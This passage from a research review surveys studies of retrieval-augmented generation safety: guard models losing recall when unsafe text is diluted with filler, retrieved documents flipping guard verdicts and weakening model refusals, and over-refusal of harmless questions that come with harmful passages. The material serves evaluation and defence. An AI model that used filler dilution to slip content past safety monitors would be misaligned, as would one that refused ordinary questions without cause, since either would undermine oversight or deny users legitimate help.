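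The experimenters first examined the last token of the input, where the guard produces its verdict. That token's attention weights cover the whole input and add up to 1. The experimenters averaged these weights across the model, then summed the shares going to the unsafe text, the filler, and fixed material such as the guard's instructions. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the unsafe text's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, and most of the lost share went to the filler. When copies of the unsafe text replaced the filler, attention to unsafe text rose.

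The inputs became 128 times longer over this range, so attention to the unsafe text fell much less than its share of the words did. The guards still gave harmful words extra weight, but they spread their attention over far more text.

The next stage is the score. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce. For a guard, the useful quantity is the margin

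margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

A guard labels an input "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. With harmless filler, the average margin on unsafe inputs shrank for all six guards, and for several of them the margin fell below zero on many inputs. With repeated unsafe text, the margin did not generally decline.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether attention, margin and recall were still correlated after adjusting for length. They used 48 data points, one for each of the six guards at each of eight lengths. The adjusted correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. The data come from only six guards, and the paper describes the result as consistent with a chain from attention to score to verdict, not as proof of cause.

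Direct interventions give stronger evidence. On inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six guards had an average recall of 47.8%. When the experimenters hid the filler and left only the unsafe text and the guard's own template visible, recall rose to 70.2%. When they hid the unsafe text and left an equally short piece of filler visible, the guards returned "unsafe" only 24.0% of the time. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. Since the "unsafe" verdicts in the filler test cannot have come from the hidden text, some of the correct verdicts on the full inputs may not have depended on the unsafe text either.

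A second intervention changed the guards' attention without changing the text. Transformers divide attention among many parallel units called heads, and in these guards the top 5% of heads accounted for 28 to 52% of all attention to the unsafe text. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured unsafe text over filler and multiplied their attention to the unsafe text by 2, 4 or 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

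Attention does affect the verdict, but boosting it in these heads recovered far less than the roughly 22 points gained by removing the filler. One possible reason is that the filler also changes how the guard processes the harmful words before the last token draws on them, which boosting attention would not repair. The paper proposes two remedies, splitting the input into pieces and sharpening attention in the selected heads.

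### A toy calculation

The heart-medication example can show how dilution works even when a model gives harmful words much more weight than other words. The weight in this toy model is invented, and no one has measured these numbers in a real guard.

Suppose that each harmful word draws w times as much attention as a harmless one, and that all attention goes to the retrieved text. If h of the n words are harmful, their combined portion of the attention is

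wh / (wh + n − h)

If each word of the bad advice has w = 20 times the weight of a harmless word, its 60 words have a total weight of 20 × 60 = 1,200. The other 240 words in its 300-word passage are harmless, so within that passage the bad advice gets 1,200/1,440, or 83%, of the attention. Among all 6,000 retrieved words, 5,940 are harmless, and its share falls to 1,200/7,140, or 17%. With 100 passages, or 30,000 words, its share would be about 4%.

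The harmful share of the text fell by a factor of 20, from 20% in the single passage to 1% in the full set, but attention to the harmful words fell only by a factor of five. In the six real guards, this attention also fell more slowly than the harmful share. For the harmful words to receive 83% of the attention in 6,000 words of text, each would need 495 times the weight of a harmless word.

In a real guard model, attention weights differ between heads and layers, some attention goes to the guard's instructions, and the guard may classify text correctly with very little attention on the harmful words. The toy model shows only that a fixed preference for harmful words gives less protection as the amount of harmless text grows.

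### Harmless documents around a harmful request

SafetyNIAH uses random or related Wikipedia text as padding, without a RAG system to choose it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used documents that a retriever had selected, and tested whether a guard gives the same verdict on a request with and without them.

They collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven datasets and used BM25 to find five Wikipedia passages for each. The five guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard labelled the request alone and then the full RAG prompt, which listed the documents first and put the request at the end. A flip is any case in which the two verdicts differ, and the flip rate is

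flip rate = number of flips / number of cases

This measure doesn't require correct labels, so it is easy to compute on a large scale. Without labels, though, it cannot show whether a change improved the verdict. She and colleagues therefore also counted negative flips, in which a correct verdict becomes wrong.

As input filters, the guards changed their verdicts on 10.9% of requests on average, and 72% of those changes were for the worse. The share of harmful requests they missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of requests, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, which works out to roughly 19 more missed requests in every 100.

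The second test used the guards as output filters. Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the RAG prompts, and each guard judged every answer twice, once with the request alone and once with the request and its documents. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. The answers had no correct labels, so She and colleagues read 150 of the flips, 30 for each guard, and judged 64% of them negative. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, though the figures for individual guards are rough because the samples were so small.

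The documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they look suspicious, the input filters flipped their verdicts about 14% of the time, but only a third of those flips were negative. In most of the others, a guard that had wrongly flagged a harmless request now let it through. The same tendency appears in SafetyNIAH, where most guards gained safe recall as they lost unsafe recall. She et al. suggest, without testing either idea, that guards may associate encyclopedia prose with safe content or may default to "safe" when an input is complicated.

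General-purpose fixes helped little. Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points when it filtered inputs and 1.5 points when it filtered outputs. Instructions to ignore the retrieved documents reduced flips for several guards, but a larger share of the remaining flips were negative for four of the five input filters.

### Why the first document matters most

She and her colleagues also varied the number of documents from one to ten. Most of the flips appeared with the first document. As an output filter, GPT-oss-20B flipped on 12.4% of cases with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other guards' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points across the range. They conclude that neither input length nor the number of documents is likely to be the main cause of the instability.

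This seems to conflict with SafetyNIAH, where recall kept falling as text was added, but calculating the harmful share of the input resolves part of the conflict. Suppose a harmful request has 20 words and each document has 170, close to the 1,000-character minimum in this test. The request makes up 100% of the input on its own, 10.5% with one document, 2.3% with five and 1.2% with ten. The first document reduces the share by far the most, so a large initial effect is compatible with dilution.

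The flip rate also doesn't show whether flips make a guard's verdicts better or worse. For Llama Guard 4 as an input filter, negative flips, which turn right verdicts into wrong ones, rose from 55% of all flips with one document to 95% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. A guard can therefore get worse while its flip rate stays about the same, and recall would show that decline.

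Dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Moving from no documents to one also places the request inside a RAG template with an instruction to use the documents, and this change alone might cause flips. Random documents also caused 1.4 to 2.6 points fewer flips than relevant ones for four of the five output filters. In SafetyNIAH, by contrast, related filler made detection slightly easier.

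The remaining difference between the tests is where the harm is. In the flip-rate tests, the request follows a label at the end of the prompt, and the guard is instructed to assess the user's last message. An output filter likewise has a specified answer to assess. In SafetyNIAH, the unsafe text can be anywhere and is unmarked. This could explain why Llama Guard 3 was the steadiest Llama Guard model on requests with five documents, yet its recall in SafetyNIAH fell 28 points as the text grew from 250 to 1,000 words.

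A harmful retrieved passage is more like the SafetyNIAH case because it is also unmarked and surrounded by harmless text. The user's question about heart medication is innocent, so a filter that focuses on it will find nothing wrong. But SafetyNIAH's needles are requests and chatbot replies, and many of them are openly dangerous. Neither study measures how often a guard catches a calmly worded paragraph of bad medical advice among 19 good ones. Ten documents is also far fewer than the 100 or 200 that some systems retrieve.

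### A guard trained on long inputs

If guards fail on long text because they learned from short text, longer training examples might help. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter guard from the software company ServiceNow, whose training data includes inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. ServiceNow tested the guard on its own set of 282 inputs, each 8,000 to 32,000 tokens long, that imitate RAG prompts, long conversations and incident reports. The developers inserted harmful or manipulative text at different points in some of these inputs.

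| Target and mode | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content, without reasoning | 99% | 96% | 1% |
| Unsafe content, with reasoning | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Attempts to manipulate a model, without reasoning | 92% | 98% | 11% |
| Attempts to manipulate a model, with reasoning | 93% | 94% | 10% |

The 96% recall is far higher than any in SafetyNIAH at similar lengths, but the two tests are not comparable. Kasundra and colleagues ran no other guard on these inputs. They also did not break the results down by length, so it is unclear whether recall falls between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The inserted text may also have been easy to recognise, since the same guard did worse on public datasets of mostly short text, with a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 11% for unsafe content. It would be odd for a guard to do better on longer inputs if the harmful material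 were equally difficult.

When AprielGuard used reasoning, writing out an explanation before its verdict, its recall for unsafe content fell from 96% to 78%. Its developers do not explain the drop. They also compared it with rival guards on a separate in-house set of records from AI agents, some as long as 32,000 tokens. AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe content without reasoning and Llama Guard 3 caught 23%, but the set mixes short and long records and includes kinds of attack that AprielGuard's training data covered. SafetyNIAH would have given a fairer comparison, but Chen and colleagues did not include AprielGuard in it.

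## Controlled tests of what models write after retrieval

Researchers measure how retrieval affects an answer by asking a model the same question with and without documents. In most of these experiments, the user asks for help with violence, crime, weapons or self-harm. Fewer experiments cover cases like the heart-medication example, where the question is innocent and the danger comes from one retrieved passage.

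### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues at Bloomberg presented their study at a peer-reviewed conference in April 2025. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieved text and then with the top five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 found for each question. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them, a rise from about 17 answers to more than 500. Anyone who tested it only without documents would have concluded that it almost never helps with harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from the same year, changed little.

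Retrieval also changed which kinds of harmful questions a model was likely to answer. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will be unsafe on the same subjects in a RAG system as it is without retrieval.

An and colleagues also tried several existing red-teaming methods, which search for prompts that make a model misbehave. These methods worked less well on RAG systems than on models without retrieval. Developers who use them to find weaknesses before release may therefore miss some in a RAG system. A system that resists attacks designed for a model without retrieval may still give unsafe answers to plain harmful questions, as eight of these models did more often with retrieval.

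### Why most unsafe answers followed safe documents

The obvious explanation would be that the Wikipedia paragraphs contained dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions with an unsafe set and 7.9% of those with a safe set. Its overall rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred:

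P(unsafe answer) = 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 = 0.0748 + 0.0167 = 0.0915

This agrees with the measured 9.2%, apart from rounding. Bayes' rule then gives the proportion of unsafe answers that followed safe documents:

P(safe documents | unsafe answer) = 0.0748 / 0.0915 ≈ 82%

Approximate counts, calculated from the same percentages, make the result easier to see.

| Retrieved set | Questions | Unsafe answers | Rate |
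|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,296 | 418 | 7.9% |
| Unsafe | 296 | 93 | 31.5% |
| All | 5,592 | 511 | 9.1% |

An unsafe retrieved set was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were about 18 times as common. If a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and Llama-3-8B had then answered the affected questions as safely as the rest, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without retrieval.

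The comparison between safe and unsafe sets was not controlled, because the retriever chose the documents and most of the unsafe retrievals concerned malware. If Llama-3-8B was more likely to answer questions about malware whatever the documents, some of the difference between 7.9% and 31.5% comes from the subject. A paragraph that passed the safety check can also contain a fact that helps with a harmful request.

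### Two sources of harmful content

An and colleagues propose two ways safe documents can lead to an unsafe answer. The model can repurpose a harmless fact, as Llama-3-8B did when it recommended police GPS trackers as a means of escape. It can also add dangerous details from its parametric knowledge, even though the prompt tells it to use only the documents. They suspect that passages related to the request help bring out this knowledge.

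*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) also reports that the harmful content in its web agents' responses came from what the model had learned in training, not from the pages. Web agents search for and read pages on their own.

In the Bloomberg tests, one safe document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and models tended to become more vulnerable as more documents were added. Sebastian Gehrmann of Bloomberg suggested in VentureBeat's *Does RAG make LLMs less safe?* that developers had not fully considered very long inputs when they trained models to be safe. If so, long text on any subject should weaken a model's refusals.

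A model can also give few unsafe answers because it is poor at finding and summarising information in documents. An and colleagues think this partly explains why Google's Gemma looked fairly safe with retrieval. Such a model will also fail on many ordinary questions, and a more capable successor may give more unsafe answers.

### Changing the documents and keeping the question

Giving the model different documents for the same question avoids the problem of subject matter. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), published in September, does this. (Kathleen Fraser of the University of Ottawa is not the Fraser who co-wrote the study of harmful sentences in long lists.) The benchmark supplies the documents directly instead of using a retriever, so a model cannot look safe merely because a poor retriever missed the dangerous article.

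Indira Saravanan and Fraser began with Wikipedia articles that contain specific, usable details about something harmful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that the articles could answer, along with a short summary of the expected harmful answer. Many of the resulting 987 questions were about explosives and cyberattacks, so they used a more even selection of 346 in their experiments, covering 20 categories that include fraud, hate crimes, chemical weapons and suicide. They left out specialised advice, such as medical advice, because whether it is harmful depends heavily on context.

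Each model received every question under four conditions:

- **No documents:** the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge.
- **Answer-bearing:** the prompt contained one article with some or all of the harmful answer.
- **On-topic:** the prompt contained articles on the same subject, almost always three, without the answer.
- **Random:** the prompt contained articles on unrelated, harmless subjects such as botanical gardens, usually three.

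In the last three conditions, the prompt included an instruction to use only the documents. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the first two kinds of document. It judged that the answer-bearing article contained the whole answer for 58% of the questions and part of it for the other 42%, and that the on-topic articles never contained the answer.

All five models were open. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer as accurate if it conveyed at least one specific piece of the expected harmful content, regardless of any warnings around it. Two people checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with 95 to 96% of them.

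The first column of results shows accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions when the documents contained the answer. The other columns show how often each model supplied the expected harmful content.

| Model and release year | Harmless questions, answer in documents | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer-bearing | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (2025) | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
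| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B (2025) | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B (2024) | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Llama and Phi gave the harmful answer only about 41% of the time. An inability to use documents cannot explain this, because all five models used them well when the question was harmless. Gemma 3 gave the harmful answer for three-quarters of the questions, although the Gemma model in the Bloomberg tests had looked safe.

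Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected models that were better at harmless questions to give more harmful answers too, but the correlation was negative (r = −0.70). They suggest that more capable models may have better safeguards. With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in five.

### When the documents contain the answer

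Accuracy measures whether the expected content appeared, but not whether a safety judge would call the answer harmful. To measure harmfulness, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three guard models and counted an answer as harmful if at least two flagged it. All five models tested gave harmful answers most often when the document contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random.

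The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates. Some answers presented the expected content as history or described nonviolent crimes, and the guards did not flag them, though many probably should have counted as harmful. Other answers gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only. The harm rate therefore probably misses some answers that would help someone with bad intentions.

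Compared with the condition without documents, harmful answers generally increased most for radiological and chemical weapons, explosives, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Many of these subjects require technical details that a small model may not know but a document can supply. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. Most categories have 20 questions or fewer, so their individual rates are uncertain.

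*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar effect with more harmful text in the prompt. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from an existing set and had a language model with weak safeguards write a passage answering each. They added the passages to a collection of Wikipedia text and used a retriever to select up to ten passages per request. With ten in the prompt, Llama Guard flagged 67.12% of Llama-3-8B's answers as harmful.

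This is much higher than the 31.5% that the same model reached in the Bloomberg tests when the Wikipedia documents were unsafe. The two studies used different questions. BehnamGhader and colleagues also used passages written specifically to fulfil the requests, while an unsafe Wikipedia paragraph may be of little help. They acknowledge that retrievers may favour machine-written text, which would make their passages easier to retrieve than similar pages written by people.

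Their results also show that a better retriever can be more dangerous. The retriever in the answer test ranked the passage written for the harmful request in its top five 78.46% of the time, compared with 34.42% for DPR, an older design, and it also did better on harmless questions. Two other retrievers, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, readily selected harmful passages even though they were built on safety-trained language models.

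Neither study shows what happens as an answer-bearing document is diluted with other text. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the answer-bearing article was alone in the prompt, while most of the on-topic and random prompts had three articles, so the conditions differ in the number of documents as well as their content. On harmless questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 87% to 27% when the prompt mixed a limited amount of answer-bearing text with distracting passages. The same might happen with harmful answers, but nobody tested this.

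### On-topic documents and Qwen

The on-topic condition tests whether related but harmless documents are enough to make a model output dangerous knowledge. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers at about the same rate as without documents, or at a lower rate. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen's rate clearly increased.

Qwen refused to answer one chemical-weapons question when it had no documents, but answered directly when the article contained the information. With random articles, it responded that the information was missing and stopped. With on-topic articles, it also responded that the information was missing, but then listed steps anyway. These steps must have come largely from parametric knowledge, and the related articles seem to have triggered them.

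Qwen's accuracy hardly shows this change. It rose from 15.9% without documents to 17.3% with on-topic ones, or about five more questions out of 346. The two results are compatible because the accuracy judge looked for one particular answer. A model that draws on its own knowledge may describe a different method, which the judge would mark as inaccurate even if it was just as dangerous. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of whether a model passes on what a document contains, but it can miss harmful content from elsewhere.

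### Refusing and lacking information

Many safety tests treat a refusal as evidence that a model's safeguards worked. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate refusals in which the model objects to the request from those in which it reports that the documents do not contain the answer.

Without documents, Phi responded to one question about a violent crime by calling the subject inappropriate and suggesting that the user contact local authorities or support organisations if worried about safety. With random documents, it replied that the documents dealt with gardening and plants and did not cover the subject. Both responses withheld the harmful information, but only the first showed that the model objected to the request.

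Across the five models, refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. This helps explain why random documents gave the safest results: the prompt told the models to use only the documents, so irrelevant documents gave them a reason not to answer. Such refusals offer little protection because they may stop once the retriever finds a document with the answer. The answer-bearing condition better tests whether a model will withhold information, because the documents already supply it.

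Automatic counts of refusals can overstate how often a model withholds information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 4,065 responses that an earlier step had marked as refusals, and human reviewers who checked a sample of 100 agreed with it about 85% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the reviewers thought the response was not a refusal. Typically, such a response apologized for lacking the documents and then gave an informative answer.

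Not all safe responses were refusals. Phi, for instance, answered a question about intercepting network traffic by warning that this was illegal and explaining how to protect a network. A test that counted only refusals as safe would score this useful answer as a failure.

### How much the judges disagree

The three guard models flagged similar shares of all answers (14.1% for Llama Guard 3, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard), but they often flagged different answers.

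Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66 with each other, while ShieldGemma's kappa with each of them was just under 0.5.

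Correcting for chance agreement matters because most answers were safe. If Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had flagged answers independently at their overall rates, they would have agreed about 72% of the time, mainly by both labelling answers safe. A kappa of 0.66 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 90% of answers. The guards disagreed on the other 10%, which is a lot when each flagged only 14 to 20% of answers.

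The disagreement is easiest to see by category:

| Harm category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma rarely flagged financial harm, possibly because its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. If it were the only guard used, models would appear almost never to help with fraud. Taking the majority of three guards reduces the effect of what any one guard misses, but when ShieldGemma misses financial harm, the other two must both flag the answer.

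The pattern across conditions was similar for all three guards, so the finding that answer-bearing documents are the most dangerous does not depend on which guard is used, though the exact percentages do. The 9.2% for Llama-3-8B in the Bloomberg tests also depends on the guard, since it comes from Llama Guard 2 alone. Verdicts can also change when a guard is given the retrieved documents along with the answer, as She and colleagues found, so two studies may get different rates from the same answers.

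### What the newer study changes

The two main studies differ in several ways that affect how far their results can be compared.

| | An and colleagues, April 2025 | Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 5,592 | 346, written to match Wikipedia articles |
| Models | Eleven, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five small or medium-sized open models |
| Documents | Top five paragraphs from BM25 | One to three articles, up to 12,000 characters each |
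| Control over content | Safety judged after retrieval | Content fixed in advance |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 | Majority of three guards |

Both studies found that retrieval can make a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse, and that harmful documents make this more likely. The newer results also partly support the earlier conclusion that the safest models without retrieval tend to remain the safest with it. Phi was the safest with and without retrieval, followed by Llama. Qwen was the exception. It ranked third without documents but gave the most harmful answers in both the answer-bearing and on-topic conditions.

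The studies disagree more about safe documents. In the Bloomberg tests, Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% with document sets judged safe. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such rise with on-topic articles in the newer test. The later model version may explain part of the difference, but the studies also define "safe" differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed any on-topic document that answered the question. The Bloomberg study checked whether documents were unsafe, so its safe sets could still include facts that directly helped with the request. Some of the 82% of unsafe answers that followed safe documents may therefore be closer to the newer test's answer-bearing condition than to its on-topic one.

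Applying both kinds of label to the same documents would settle this. If most of the Bloomberg sets that led to unsafe answers contained part of the answer, better filtering could help more than the Bayes calculation suggests. If most did not, parametric knowledge would be the larger problem.

### Length on its own

The newer results also suggest that long text does not by itself weaken refusals. Random documents made every model safer than it was without documents. The answer-bearing prompts produced more harm than the on-topic prompts, even though they usually contained only one article and the on-topic prompts three. She et al. likewise concluded that length was unlikely to be the main reason guard models changed their verdicts.

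These texts were not very long, however. Three articles of 12,000 characters each come to roughly 9,000 tokens, and many of the random prompts may have been much shorter. In one published entry, the three random articles total 8,261 characters, which is less than the single answer-bearing article (9,217) and about a quarter as long as the on-topic articles. The test shows that adding a few thousand tokens of unrelated text did not cause harmful answers in these five models, but it did not cover the 51,000 tokens that a system might use when it retrieves 200 passages.

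Agent tests with longer inputs had mixed results. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the main text reports that it only halved. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high. All three models date from 2025.

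Grok's lower refusal rate at 200,000 tokens did not mean that it caused more harm, because its performance had dropped to zero even on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the extra refusals by other models had causes unrelated to safety training. Very long input can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model, but these tests used multi-step tasks with tools, not questions answered from retrieved passages.

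The wording of the prompt may matter too. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models with retrieval refused at rates close to those of models altered to remove their safeguards. It suggests that instructions such as "search the web" or "summarize content" direct a model towards completing the task. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, prompts with documents used a different instruction from prompts without them, so comparing the two includes the effect of the instruction. Comparisons among the three document conditions avoid this problem because the instruction stayed the same.

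### Harmless questions with harmful passages

A model may refuse to answer an innocent question when the retriever returns harmful text. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested this by giving models controlled mixtures of three, five or seven harmful and harmless texts. One medical example combined an ordinary question about assessing chest pain with two harmless texts and one about a forged medical document.

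Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, averaged over all the mixtures. Qwen1.5-7B, also from 2024, refused 4.7%. For Llama, refusals increased steeply with the number of harmful texts, and a single harmful text between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate. Raising the total from three texts to seven in the same pattern increased refusals by about 20 to 25%. Chemical questions were affected most, followed by medical and legal ones.

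Maskey and colleagues suggest that Qwen refused less because it reasons before answering. This is doubtful, since Qwen1.5 is a chat model without a separate reasoning stage. It may be less cautious about harmful text in its prompt, which would also fit how the later Qwen-2.5 responds to harmful questions.

The judge checked only whether the model attempted an answer, so it counted an answer that repeated the harmful text the same as one that ignored it. A low refusal rate in this test therefore does not necessarily indicate safety. In the heart-medication example, a refusal would leave the patient without useful information, but an answer that repeated the advice to stop the tablets could cause serious harm.

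The harmful share was also much higher than in the example. In every mixture with harmful material, at least one text in seven was harmful, and sometimes all of them were. One bad passage among 20 would probably cause fewer refusals, especially if it was calmly worded, but these results do not show how many fewer.

Maskey and colleagues also tried to reduce the refusals by shifting Llama's activations towards those it has when answering safe questions. The refusal rate fell from 53.4% to 4.3%. They chose the settings using some of the test questions, which probably makes this figure too optimistic. They report that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions, so it is hard to tell how many harmful requests the altered model would answer.

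### Evidence on newer models

Most of the controlled results come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and nearly all of those models are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little in the Bloomberg tests, which suggests that better safeguards can carry over to RAG, but that model is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser have released their benchmark and encourage researchers with internal access to commercial models to run it.

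*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026) reports the closest test on leading 2026 models, though it does not involve retrieval. The researchers put sets of eight examples of risky financial or extreme-sports advice into prompts, then asked questions on other subjects to see whether a few bad examples make a model behave badly more generally. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main model and chose Grok 4.1 as a second susceptible one. They also screened GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

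Harmful text in the prompt did not produce the effect by itself. The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the examples as something to continue. A RAG prompt normally presents passages as sources to consult, so they may have less of this effect. That would need a separate test, because a model can keep its general behaviour and still repeat one piece of bad advice from a document it was told to use.

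## Tests with web-searching agents and long natural documents

Most controlled tests use short documents that experimenters chose for their content. Real web pages and long reports are closer to what deployed systems retrieve, but experimenters have less control over them. When a real page changes an answer, the cause could be its subject, length or tone, or a single sentence in it.

As in the controlled tests, nearly all the requests are themselves harmful, so the results mainly show whether retrieved text weakens a model's refusals.

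### Wikipedia and the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Cheng Yu and colleagues tested each of five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. Four were open models with three to seven billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini. The requests came from four existing collections. Two invite stereotyped answers about groups of people, one contains 200 unsafe requests, and one contains 250 harmful tasks written for web agents.

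A separate judge model classified each response as a refusal or not and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 is the least biased or least harmful. The table averages the published results over the five models. Its web columns show results for the web agent built with the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

| Requests | Refused, no retrieval | Refused, Wikipedia | Refused, web | Score, no retrieval | Score, Wikipedia | Score, web |
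|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, first set | 90% | 70% | 63% | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Stereotypes, second set | 75% | 53% | 52% | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Unsafe requests | 97% | 80% | 78% | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Harmful web tasks | 84% | 63% | 61% | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 |

Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens, but most of the drop came with access to Wikipedia, when refusals fell by 17 to 22 points. Access to the open web reduced them by only another one to seven points. On three of the four sets, the web agent's average score was slightly better than the Wikipedia agent's.

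The bias results are hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote questions about imaginary scenes as general questions that a search could help answer, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. That question has a factual answer, and a model that looks up the statistics is not necessarily biased. In one published example, about domestic violence, the responses with and without retrieval both stated that most victims are women. Also, a response that avoided stereotypes without discussing them got only 3 out of 5 under the scoring rules for this set.

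The drop in refusals on plainly harmful requests is stronger evidence. Instructing the web agent to consider safety before searching and again before answering raised its average refusal rate by 5 to 13 points, but the rate remained below the level without retrieval on every set.

Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. On the harmful web tasks, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 82% of requests without retrieval and 24% with retrieval from Wikipedia. The 27-billion-parameter version refused 91% without retrieval and 70% with it. A gap remained at every size, as Yu and colleagues stress, but it shrank from 58 points in the smaller model to 21 in the larger one.

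### Whether the content matters

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the decline is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. Their evidence comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, running as three Wikipedia agents. The first fetched a single document, the second ran four rounds of searches and took ten documents each time, and the third did the same with better search terms. On a separate fact-checking dataset, the better terms raised the share of needed documents among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%.

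Most of the drop in safety appeared with a single document. Adding more documents increased the drop only slightly, and better search terms often reduced it slightly.

The number of documents and the accuracy of the search mattered little for this model. The results don't show that content is unimportant, because every document came from Wikipedia and the experiment did not compare harmful documents with harmless ones, or relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The step from no retrieval to one document also added the agent's instructions to search and answer, so the document alone may not explain any change at that step.

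*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, a 2026 paper by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, varied the content directly. Its dataset, HarmURLBench, pairs 320 harmful requests from an existing test set with 1,405 real web pages. The researchers aimed to find five pages on related subjects for each request, one at each level of a five-point stance scale. Level 1 pages oppose the harmful act, for instance by warning against it, and level 5 pages directly enable it. GPT-4 assigned the levels, and two people who rated a sample of 300 pages mostly gave the same or a neighbouring level.

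Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fetched a page the user specified and then responded to a harmful request. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Related, level 1 (opposes the act) | 2.25 |
| Related, level 2 | 2.73 |
| Related, level 3 (neutral) | 2.71 |
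| Related, level 4 | 2.71 |
| Related, level 5 (enables the act) | 2.91 |

Across all the related pages, 47.1% of responses scored 3 or more, compared with 28.7% without a page. With unrelated pages, the average score was about the same as without retrieval. The scores therefore depend heavily on what the agent retrieves, or at least on the subject of the page.

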